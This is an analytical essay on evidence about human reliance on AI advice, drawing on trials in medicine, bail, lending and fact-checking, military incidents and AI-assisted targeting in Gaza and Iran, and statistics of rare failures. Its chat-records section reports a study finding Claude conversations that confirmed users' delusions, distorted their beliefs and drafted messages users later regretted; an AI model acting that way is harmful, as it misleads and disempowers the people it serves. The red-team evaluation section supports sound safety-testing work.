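Other medical trials found that doctors barely used good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 attending physicians and residents reviewed up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That model is now old, but the biology trials also found that people can gain almost nothing from a better adviser, since models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

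These doctors had no planted errors to follow, so their results don't contradict the Pakistani trial. A doctor can ignore a correct diagnosis in one case and accept a wrong one in the next, and the nine-country aircraft survey found both kinds of mistake. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes the same limitation in earlier randomized trials. It tested a voice-based system during simulated consultations, while doctors were still asking questions and forming their first ideas.

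Trials with real patients can measure how AI advice affects their health. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that an early-warning system called CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by 7.5%. Patients monitored by CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The extra transfers could mean that staff caught more emergencies or reacted to more false alarms, but the fall in sepsis suggests that many of the transfers did some good.

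This is much stronger evidence of a benefit than any test on old records, but it doesn't refute the nurse study, because the two measured different things. CONCERN could help most patients and still mislead nurses about a few, and those few would barely change the average length of stay.

In a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from family doctors to specialists, researchers looked for direct signs that doctors were copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not tell which doctors' notes were written with the chatbot's help, and that diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. It is good evidence against widespread copying, but a dangerous suggestion accepted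 once in every few hundred consultations would leave no visible pattern in the notes.

### Judges with and without a risk score

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a judge sets the terms of their release before trial. The judge can accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or demand cash bail, which can keep people in jail if they can't pay. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. It then recommends a signature bond, small cash bail or large cash bail.

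*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomized whether judges saw this advice. The court's clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. A computer calculated the assessment for every case, but the judge received it only if a particular digit of the case number was even. This is nearly as good as a coin toss, because defendants can't choose their case numbers and the digit is unrelated to the crime. The study ran from mid-2017 to 2019, and the analysis covers 1,891 cases.

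The judges did respond to the advice. They made the same choice as the algorithm between a signature bond and cash bail in 70% of cases without seeing its advice, and in 76% when they saw it. They demanded cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the advice and 25.2% without. Some defendants received cash bail because of the advice and about as many avoided it, so anyone who looked only at the overall bail rate would conclude that the judges had ignored the algorithm.

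It is much harder to find out whether the advice improved the judges' decisions. Imai and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond followed by a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The court's records show the first kind but not the second, because even if someone pays the bail and commits no crime, the money at stake may be the reason.

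| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail, conduct on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Random assignment provides a way around part of the problem. The share of defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both columns, apart from chance. Each of these people either received a signature bond, and appears in the first row, or received unnecessary cash bail, and is hidden in the third. If the first row grows, the hidden group must shrink by the same amount:

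change in unnecessary bail = harmless releases without the advice − harmless releases with it

Here that is 52.4% − 53.1%, or about −0.7 percentage points. The advice seems to have slightly reduced the share of defendants who received unnecessary bail, though nobody knows the share itself. The calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for instance, police watched people with high scores more closely.

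The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad, so Imai and colleagues let the reader choose a weight:

change in harm = change in releases followed by a crime + *w* × change in unnecessary bail

The weight *w* is the harm of one unnecessary bail relative to one release followed by a crime. If the two are equally bad, *w* is 1, and the advice reduced mistakes by a little under two percentage points. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about nine points fewer mistakes to over five points more, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Imai and colleagues conclude that the advice did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The true effect could also be larger than the comparison suggests if judges applied what they learned from the scores to cases where they didn't see scores.

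Imai and colleagues also asked what would happen if the algorithm decided alone, although no defendants were treated that way. In the cases where judges saw no advice, the algorithm would have required cash bail from 36% of defendants, compared with the judges' 25%. For 89 people, the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash, so nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. The team therefore calculated the best and worst possible results. They found that the algorithm alone would do worse than the judges, especially if unnecessary bail counts as a serious harm, and that it would impose more unnecessary bail on non-white defendants.

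A military command could use the same method by showing its officers a system's recommendation for a random half of routine reports. But missing outcomes are a bigger problem in war, since a government that strikes first because an AI predicts an attack can never learn whether the attack would have come. The court could at least compare hundreds of decisions in each group, and its estimate was still uncertain by several points.

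### Independent judgments before comparison

If people are poor at telling good advice from bad, an institution could use a procedure that doesn't require them to. Berger and colleagues tested one in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the advice either, breaks the tie. The researchers reconstructed this procedure from their ten existing datasets instead of running a new experiment, combining the AI's answers with those of people who had decided alone.

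The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it did at least slightly better in every dataset. The improvement came because the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice that contradicted them. The drawback is that the procedure needed this extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

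When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the advice and 17 points less accurate than giving them no advice. People who receive wrong advice often stick to a correct first answer, but the second person has no first answer to keep. That person also tends to find the same cases difficult as the AI, and rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time.

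Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, these figures mean that, per hundred decisions, people made roughly eight fewer mistakes when it was right and nearly three more when it was wrong. The procedure is therefore better if all mistakes are equally bad, but worse if accepting a wrong answer from the AI does more than about three times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a recommendation to launch missiles, so the procedure that was most accurate in these datasets might be more dangerous in a crisis.

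### Simpler signals for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong varied what an AI showed 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience, as they approved or denied past applications from the lender Home Credit. Each specialist made 50 decisions in five randomly ordered blocks. In one block they had no AI, and in another they saw its estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

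| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Less information led to better decisions because the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. An estimate of 55% often failed to persuade a doubtful specialist to approve. The message "above 50%" is more persuasive because it could mean 95% as well as 55%. The choice of cut-off mattered, since neither 30% nor 70% did better than the full estimate.

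The specialists would have done even better by always following the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time on its own. It had all the information they had and more, so their own judgment added nothing. The simpler signal helped by making them follow the AI more closely. The same signal could lead people to make mistakes when they have information the AI lacks, such as news that a convoy of food trucks is due that night.

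Lending, like the courts, has missing outcomes, because a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Dreyfuss and Hoong used only applications that Home Credit had approved, so they knew the outcome of every case. However, specialists might respond differently to the riskier applicants the lender had rejected.

### Underweighting the advice but checking less

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), an experiment led from MIT, found that people can give an AI's advice too little weight and still become careless because of it. Members of the American public judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the internet before answering. An AI based on GPT-4o gave them the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities using about 42,000 statements with known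 answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. When the AI was completely uncertain, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People could therefore improve on the AI's answers mostly when it was uncertain.

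Yet people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on statements it was unsure about. This is compatible with underweighting the AI, because people can skip a search and then trust their own hunch. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underweighting almost entirely to overconfidence, not distrust of the AI. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true.

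Part of the time difference may arise because statements that are easy for an AI are also easy for people. The second stage, with about 2,000 people, allows a fairer comparison because it randomly varied whether they saw the AI's probabilities. Seeing them saved about four seconds per statement, or 8%, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort did little damage to accuracy. But an average over thousands of statements may again hide the important case. If an AI confidently reports a missile launch that isn't happening, the only remaining protection is the few minutes that officers spend checking.

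The second stage also compared five ways to divide the work. The table adds the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |
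| AI decides everything | 73.3% |

Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing fact-checkers its advice on the rest made no significant difference. Showing the advice as three levels worked about as well as showing the exact probability, whereas for loan specialists a single cut-off worked better. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers could find information the AI lacked, so there was less to gain from pushing them to follow it. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

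### How a human signature affects the next person

These procedures all end with a single decision, but in many institutions the person who reviews AI advice passes it on to someone else. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this arrangement at a large German savings bank. An AI recommended investments in personal loans, and the researchers randomly assigned customers to receive either the AI's own advice or advice over which a banker had the final say.

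The bankers changed the advice but made it neither better nor worse on average. Customers still followed it more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for risky investments. A further experiment suggested that having a person involved made them more comfortable with the advice, but that they didn't think it was more accurate.

The bank's customers made more money as a result because the advice was good. The same effect would be dangerous with bad advice. If the duty officer approves the strike on the food trucks without improving on the system's analysis, a commander may trust the recommendation more than if it had come directly from the software, and so check it less carefully.

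### Which procedures suit a one-off emergency

Testing the officers and the AI together carries over most directly, because it doesn't require a real emergency. A headquarters can run its officers through simulated alarms, including some that the AI gets wrong, and report separately how they do when the AI is wrong. The simulations still have to resemble the failures of a real crisis. Tests of the AI or the officers alone have the same limitation, and they also miss how one affects the other.

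Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is also practical in an emergency. An officer can record a first judgment in a few seconds, provided they can see the underlying data and not only the system's summary. However, the rule for settling disagreements would have to change. Berger and colleagues let the second person decide, which suits tasks where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For an irreversible strike, a safer rule is to hold fire unless the officer's judgment and the AI's answer both support the strike.

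Suppose two people and an AI each mistake 10% of food trucks for military ones, independently of each other. If the second person breaks ties between the first person and the AI, about 2.8% of food trucks would be hit. Requiring the first person and the AI to agree would lower this to 1%, but more military trucks would escape. If each also misses 10% of military trucks, 19% would escape under the stricter rule, compared with 2.8% with the tiebreaker. Neither rule helps if a false sensor reading misleads everyone at once.

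A single cut-off is much riskier to borrow from lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong could use 50% because they paid specialists equally for correct approvals and correct denials. In general, someone should act only if

probability that the threat is real > *m* ÷ (*m* + 1)

where *m* is how many times worse it is to act on a false threat than to ignore a real one. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If acting wrongly is 99 times worse, it is 99%. In the false-alarm experiment with North Korea, the AI put the chance of a launch at 67%. A display with a 50% cut-off would have reported this as a threat and hidden the one-in-three chance that there was none.

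Letting the AI decide whenever it is confident is the method least suited to detecting nuclear attacks. In the fact-checking experiment, the designers could rely on the AI's confidence because they had tens of thousands of answers to check it against. There is no such record of nuclear attacks, so nobody can know whether a system that reports 99% confidence that an attack is under way would be right 99% of the time.

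## Evidence from accidents and real use

The evidence from real use includes records of false alarms, mistaken shootdowns and wars in which armies used AI to help choose targets. These cases involve trained people in real danger, which no experiment can reproduce. They also reveal causes that an experimenter might never think to test, such as a missing radio or an old entry in a database. A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible.

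Case reports rarely prove that advice caused a decision, however. Suppose the duty officer approves the strike on the food trucks 40 seconds after the system recommends it, and the drivers die. Investigators can establish all of that without learning what the officer would have done with no recommendation. In the earlier made-up comparison, 30% of officers approved the strike after wrong advice and 12% approved it with no advice. If the advice never put anyone off striking, then

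probability that the advice caused a particular strike = (30% − 12%) ÷ 30% = 60%

Of every 30 officers who approved, 12 would have approved anyway, and the investigators can't tell whether this officer is one of them. In a real case, they usually don't know the two percentages either.

Disasters and narrow escapes also attract far more attention than ordinary decisions. Nobody writes a report when a system correctly identifies an airliner and the crew lets it pass. The share of famous cases in which people trusted a machine too much is therefore a poor estimate of how often people make that mistake.

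### Three cases before modern AI

The systems in these cases followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but people had to decide whether to believe them, often within minutes.

| Case | What the system reported | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Satellites detected five American missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told superiors it was a false alarm | No retaliation |
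| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Radar data on the USS Vincennes showed an aircraft climbing | Crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, and the captain fired | 290 people died |
| Patriot friendly fire, 2003 | The air-defence system classified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles | The crews accepted the classifications, and the batteries shot down both aircraft | Three airmen died |

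Soviet investigators traced the 1983 alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. These reasons come mainly from interviews given years afterwards. There is little evidence from the time of how he reached his decision, because he failed to keep the log during the incident, for which his superiors reprimanded him. The case shows that an officer can reject a false warning, but it doesn't prove that Petrov's doubt prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch missiles and the people above him might have doubted the alarm too.

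Kahn and colleagues use Flight 655 as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. But according to the US Navy's investigation, Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, and didn't label it an airliner. An operator had also linked the aircraft to a military code, which probably came from another plane at the airport Flight 655 had just left.

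The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack from the air. The investigators concluded that stress and expectation had led people to misread their data, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The crew members who reported a descent seem to have believed they were reading it from their screens, so they ignored correct information from the machine without necessarily distrusting it.

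The Patriot incidents look more like automation bias. Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that the crews trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado described a crew with little to check the classification against. Their communications equipment had not arrived, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

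The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that friendly aircraft and Patriot units could have encountered each other millions of times during the war, so even a tiny chance of failure could lead to an accident. At a rate of one shootdown per million encounters, three million encounters would produce about three shootdowns. An experiment with 500 simulated encounters would have a 0.05% chance of producing even one.

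The three cases don't support a general rule about trusting machines. More suspicion of the system could have saved the aircrews in 2003, but the passengers in 1988 could have been saved if the crew had paid more attention to its data. Petrov could check ground radar for independent evidence, while the Patriot crew had almost none.

### Disputed accounts from Gaza

The Israeli military has used software to help find targets in Gaza, but how people used its results is much less certain. Human Rights Watch says in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated tools there, some of which use AI. Kahn and colleagues name two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting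 Cycle*, based on reports of such systems' use since October 2023, that they increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets.

The Israeli military disputes part of this. In a reply to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must check its results independently.

+972 Magazine's report that reviews took as little as 20 seconds is also disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, instead attribute what happened with Lavender to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested but sees in it a familiar pattern in which time pressure reduces approval to a formality. Neither side has published records that would settle the matter. Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret,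 because it could describe the whole review or only the last step after other analysts had worked for hours.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers approved targets without looking at the evidence, giving them more time could save lives. But if commanders had decided to accept anyone with an 80% chance of being a fighter, an officer could spend an hour on each name and still approve people with a one-in-five chance of being civilians. Measures of automation bias would not detect that deliberate choice about risk.

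### AI in the war with Iran

American officials have openly acknowledged using AI in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision.

The main system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that it can suggest targets and help rank them, and that it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven, combined with these models, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the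 creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven in Iran.

The pace of the strikes doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. American forces struck a target about every three minutes, but about 21 reviewers on duty at any time could have given each target an hour of one person's attention. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would normally check a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. That doesn't establish how long the check takes or whether it happened every time.

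The worst known mistake of the war came on its first day, when at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab (Associated Press, 2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. Iranian state media put the number at 182, according to Egypt Independent, whose sources also say the military had relied at least partly on outdated intelligence about the site.

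Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, Albergotti reported that human analysts were to blame because they had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's databases did not share information. In October, EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

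All of this could be true at once. If a database still listed the school as part of a naval base, Maven could have passed the mistake on, and a reviewer who consulted the same database would have had little reason to object. In that case, officers working from a paper list might have ordered the same strike. But Maven's speed could have shortened the review, or put the school on the first day's list when a slower process would have left it for later. The public evidence isn't good enough to show which of these happened.

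The Pentagon's findings might help, but they were still unpublished on October 23. A week earlier, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) had reported that officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic may not be able to answer that question either, since Amnesty International USA reports that its chief executive did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

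### When correct recommendations increase destruction

In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Islamic State's leader. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that an early version of Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

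Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. But if people really had missed the vehicle, the attack probably wouldn't have happened without Maven. The case is unusual because the AI's role is fairly clear, although people decided to treat the vehicle as a threat.

*Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2026) argues that an army can come closer to destroying everything the law allows when software finds more targets than people can. The laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but don't require it. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, and sometimes because they can't find every target. Software removes much of this last limit, and the effect is stronger if hatred of the enemy has already weakened an army's other reasons for restraint.

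Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Over a year, that would be 18,250 targets. The effect on civilians depends on more than the number of targets:

civilian deaths = targets found × share attacked × average civilian deaths per attack

Suppose people find 100 targets a year, and the army attacks 80% of them, killing an average of 0.5 civilians per attack. That makes 40 civilian deaths a year. Now suppose an AI finds 18,250 targets a year, and the army attacks only 40% of them, killing an average of 0.25 civilians per attack. That makes 1,825 deaths a year, more than 45 times as many. This could happen even if every target were lawful and every officer reviewed the evidence properly.

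Counting errors, whether per decision or per shift as suggested earlier for uplift trials, can't detect this increase, because there may be no errors to count. Most experiments on targeting give every participant the same number of cases, which rules out the effect. To look for it, researchers could give teams of officers a simulated city and a week of fighting, randomly assign some teams target-finding software, and let every team attack as much or as little as it chose. They would mainly measure total destruction, but also whether each team achieved its objective.

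The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky acknowledges. An army without such software might cause just as much destruction with the targets it already had. An army might also have too few aircraft or bombs to attack thousands of extra targets, in which case a longer list could save lives by letting commanders choose targets with fewer civilians nearby. By Albergotti's account, the site in Minab, Iran, probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades, so people probably found at least some of the targets in Iran without AI.

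Before-and-after comparisons offer only weak evidence. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm then increased, with no sign that Maven had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven. The finding casts doubt on claims that Maven made the campaign safer, but doesn't show that Maven made it deadlier.

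Shereshevsky suggests that the law could limit AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets, or presume such strikes illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, but recognises that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

### What chat records reveal

AI companies hold records of a huge number of conversations in which people ask for advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its two lead authors worked at Anthropic. The paper studied "disempowerment", meaning that someone comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values.

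One Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures: how far the AI could distort the user's beliefs, how far the user handed moral judgments to the AI, and how far the user handed it personal decisions. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as a severe distortion of belief.

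This was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of people acting against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

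About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got positive ratings more often than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to find this kind of harm.

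The rates depend on the accuracy of the model's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated every conversation as mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Rare problems are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

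The researchers could see what people wrote but not what they did afterwards. They think their rates for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. Some cases were probably missed this way, but false positives could have raised the rates. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who hadn't used Claude. Users often sought out and built on the distorted beliefs themselves, and some might have acted on them anyway.

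The study is useful for finding patterns that experimenters might not have thought to test, such as people asking for word-for-word scripts to use in their romantic lives and returning for the next instruction. It is much less useful for studying catastrophe, because its scale measures how strongly a conversation might influence someone, not how much damage would follow. Consumer chats are also weak evidence of how an officer uses a targeting system on a classified network.

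### The records that investigators would need

Military commands could keep much better records than the ones behind these disputes. The table lists the most useful.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The advice as it appeared on the screen, including confidence levels and sources | Whether the advice was wrong, and whether the officer could have noticed |
| The officer's own judgment before seeing the advice | Whether the officer changed their mind |
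| Time spent and evidence opened | Whether anyone checked the advice, and against what |
| Approvals and overrides, with reasons | How often people accepted or rejected advice |
| What the target turned out to be | Which decisions were mistakes |

Existing proposals cover part of this list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs and readable records of an AI system's reasoning, and to make a specific person accountable for each engagement that involves one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by users, much as the armed services already report other mishaps. Mishap reports can show how things go wrong, but not how often, because they leave out the decisions that nobody questioned. To calculate a rate, investigators need the same kind of record for every decision.

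Talbert proposes that a system should hide its confidence level until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, and that an officer should write one sentence explaining why a target qualifies before authorising a strike. Both steps are meant to make people think, but they would also leave evidence for investigators. In Talbert's version, the analyst sees the recommendation before making the initial judgment. The recommendation's influence would be easier to measure if the analyst recorded a judgment before seeing it, when there is time.

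A log also has to include what the system left out. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, an AI monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a disguised man leaving by a side exit and gave that camera's footage low priority. An analyst found him only because another sensor suggested he had left, prompting a search of the old footage. A log of the system's recommendations would not have shown the error. The same is true when software shows a commander one target and filters out the alternatives. Talbert distinguishes this problem from automation bias because the commander never sees the other options.

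Outcomes are the hardest part to record. Someone has to find out what was in the trucks after a strike, and preferably check a sample of the targets that officers refused to attack. Without those checks, investigators can count how often officers overrode the software but can't tell which overrides were wise. The people who assess the damage should be independent of the command that ordered the strike, because a log that counts only the civilian deaths a military admits will make both its software and its officers look more accurate than they are.

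## From experimental rates to the chance of a catastrophe

Researchers could use better records to measure how often officers act on bad advice, but not how often this leads to a catastrophe such as nuclear war, because measuring that rate would require many such catastrophes. They can instead split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances together.

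### A simple estimate

expected harmful acts = critical decisions × chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the person follows wrong advice × chance that later checks fail

Suppose, for illustration, that officers make 1,000 decisions about striking vehicles and the advice is wrong 1% of the time, giving ten wrong recommendations. If officers follow 8.3% of these, as the West Point cadets did in the aircraft experiment, they follow an expected 0.83 wrong recommendations. At the young civilians' rate of 18.2%, they follow 1.82. If later checks miss one in ten of these mistakes, the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.083 at the cadets' rate and 0.182 at the civilians' rate. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 8% at the cadets' rate and 17% at the civilians' rate.

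Each chance must apply to the cases that got through the previous step. A commander who catches 90% of ordinary mistakes might catch only 20% when the commander sees the same false sensor reading that caused the mistake. The expected number of mistaken strikes would then be eight times as high, at 0.66 or 1.46. The chance of wrong advice also depends on the task. When a system warns of something as rare as a nuclear attack, nearly every alarm may be false, as the earlier false-alarm calculation showed.

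The estimate is very uncertain because it multiplies three uncertain inputs. Suppose the advice could be wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time, people could follow between 5% and 60% of wrong advice, and later checks could miss between 1% and 50% of the errors that reach them. The expected number of mistaken strikes in 1,000 decisions could then be anywhere from 0.0005 to 15, a 30,000-fold range. Following rates, which most of the experiments measure, contribute a factor of 12 to that range, and the other two inputs contribute a factor of 50 each. More experiments on reliance alone would therefore not make the estimate much more precise.

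To estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as a war, researchers would need to multiply again by the chance that a mistaken strike on food trucks starts one. They have almost no data on that.

### Subtracting the mistakes people make alone

The formula should count only the harm that advice adds. In the aircraft experiment, people counted as following wrong advice only if they gave up a right answer, so the 8.3% and 18.2% already exclude mistakes they would have made alone. For other experiments, the rate in the group with no AI has to be subtracted. In the experiment with a false warning of a North Korean attack, this leaves an increase of about 23 percentage points to use in the formula.

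The formula also ignores the mistakes that advice prevents. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets that allow a rough comparison of people with and without advice. When the AI was right, advice made people about 5.5 percentage points more accurate, and when it was wrong, about 5.3 points less accurate. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, advice prevented about 4.2 mistakes in every hundred decisions and added about 1.2. Counting changed answers gives larger numbers for both, but the pattern is the same. On these figures, advice does more harm than good if the mistakes it adds are more than about three and a half times as bad as those it prevents.

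With a rare disaster, the ratio can be far larger. Suppose officers working alone make 50 minor mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a new system cuts this to 20. But once in every 10 million decisions, the system causes a disaster as bad as a million minor mistakes. This adds the equivalent of 100 minor mistakes to the expected harm per 1,000 decisions, so the total rises from 50 to 120 even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. An experiment with 1,000 decisions would have only a one in 10,000 chance of including the disaster, so it would almost certainly show only the improvement.

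### What a clean record can prove

Suppose officers face 500 false alarms in a simulator and never launch. The true launch rate could still be above zero. Statisticians ask how high it could be while still producing a clean record 5% of the time. If *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of independent trials, then

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 500 alarms, the upper bound is about six launches per 1,000 alarms. Showing that officers launch after fewer than one in a million false alarms would take about three million false alarms without a launch. Regulators use the same rule for medicines. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in a trial.

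*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean test run, one with no harmful answers, is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. A clean run of 520 prompts raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the lower rate is still half of it, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts can't double those odds. The same tests work well for common harms. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

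Kaur's calculations suggest that tests that better separate dangerous models from safe ones are more useful than longer tests. If a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time, a single pass is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure in the example above. The same reasoning supports planting errors in advice. At the cadets' following rate, and with checks that miss one mistake in ten, a mistaken strike would occur about once in 12,000 decisions. Researchers would rarely see one by waiting for it to happen, but they can estimate the following rate from a few hundred planted errors if they assume that people treat planted errors like real ones.

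A disaster could also come from a kind of failure that nobody has thought to plant. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next animal observed will belong to a new species. The classic version divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 exercises produced eight kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next exercise would reveal a new kind would be about 0.8%.

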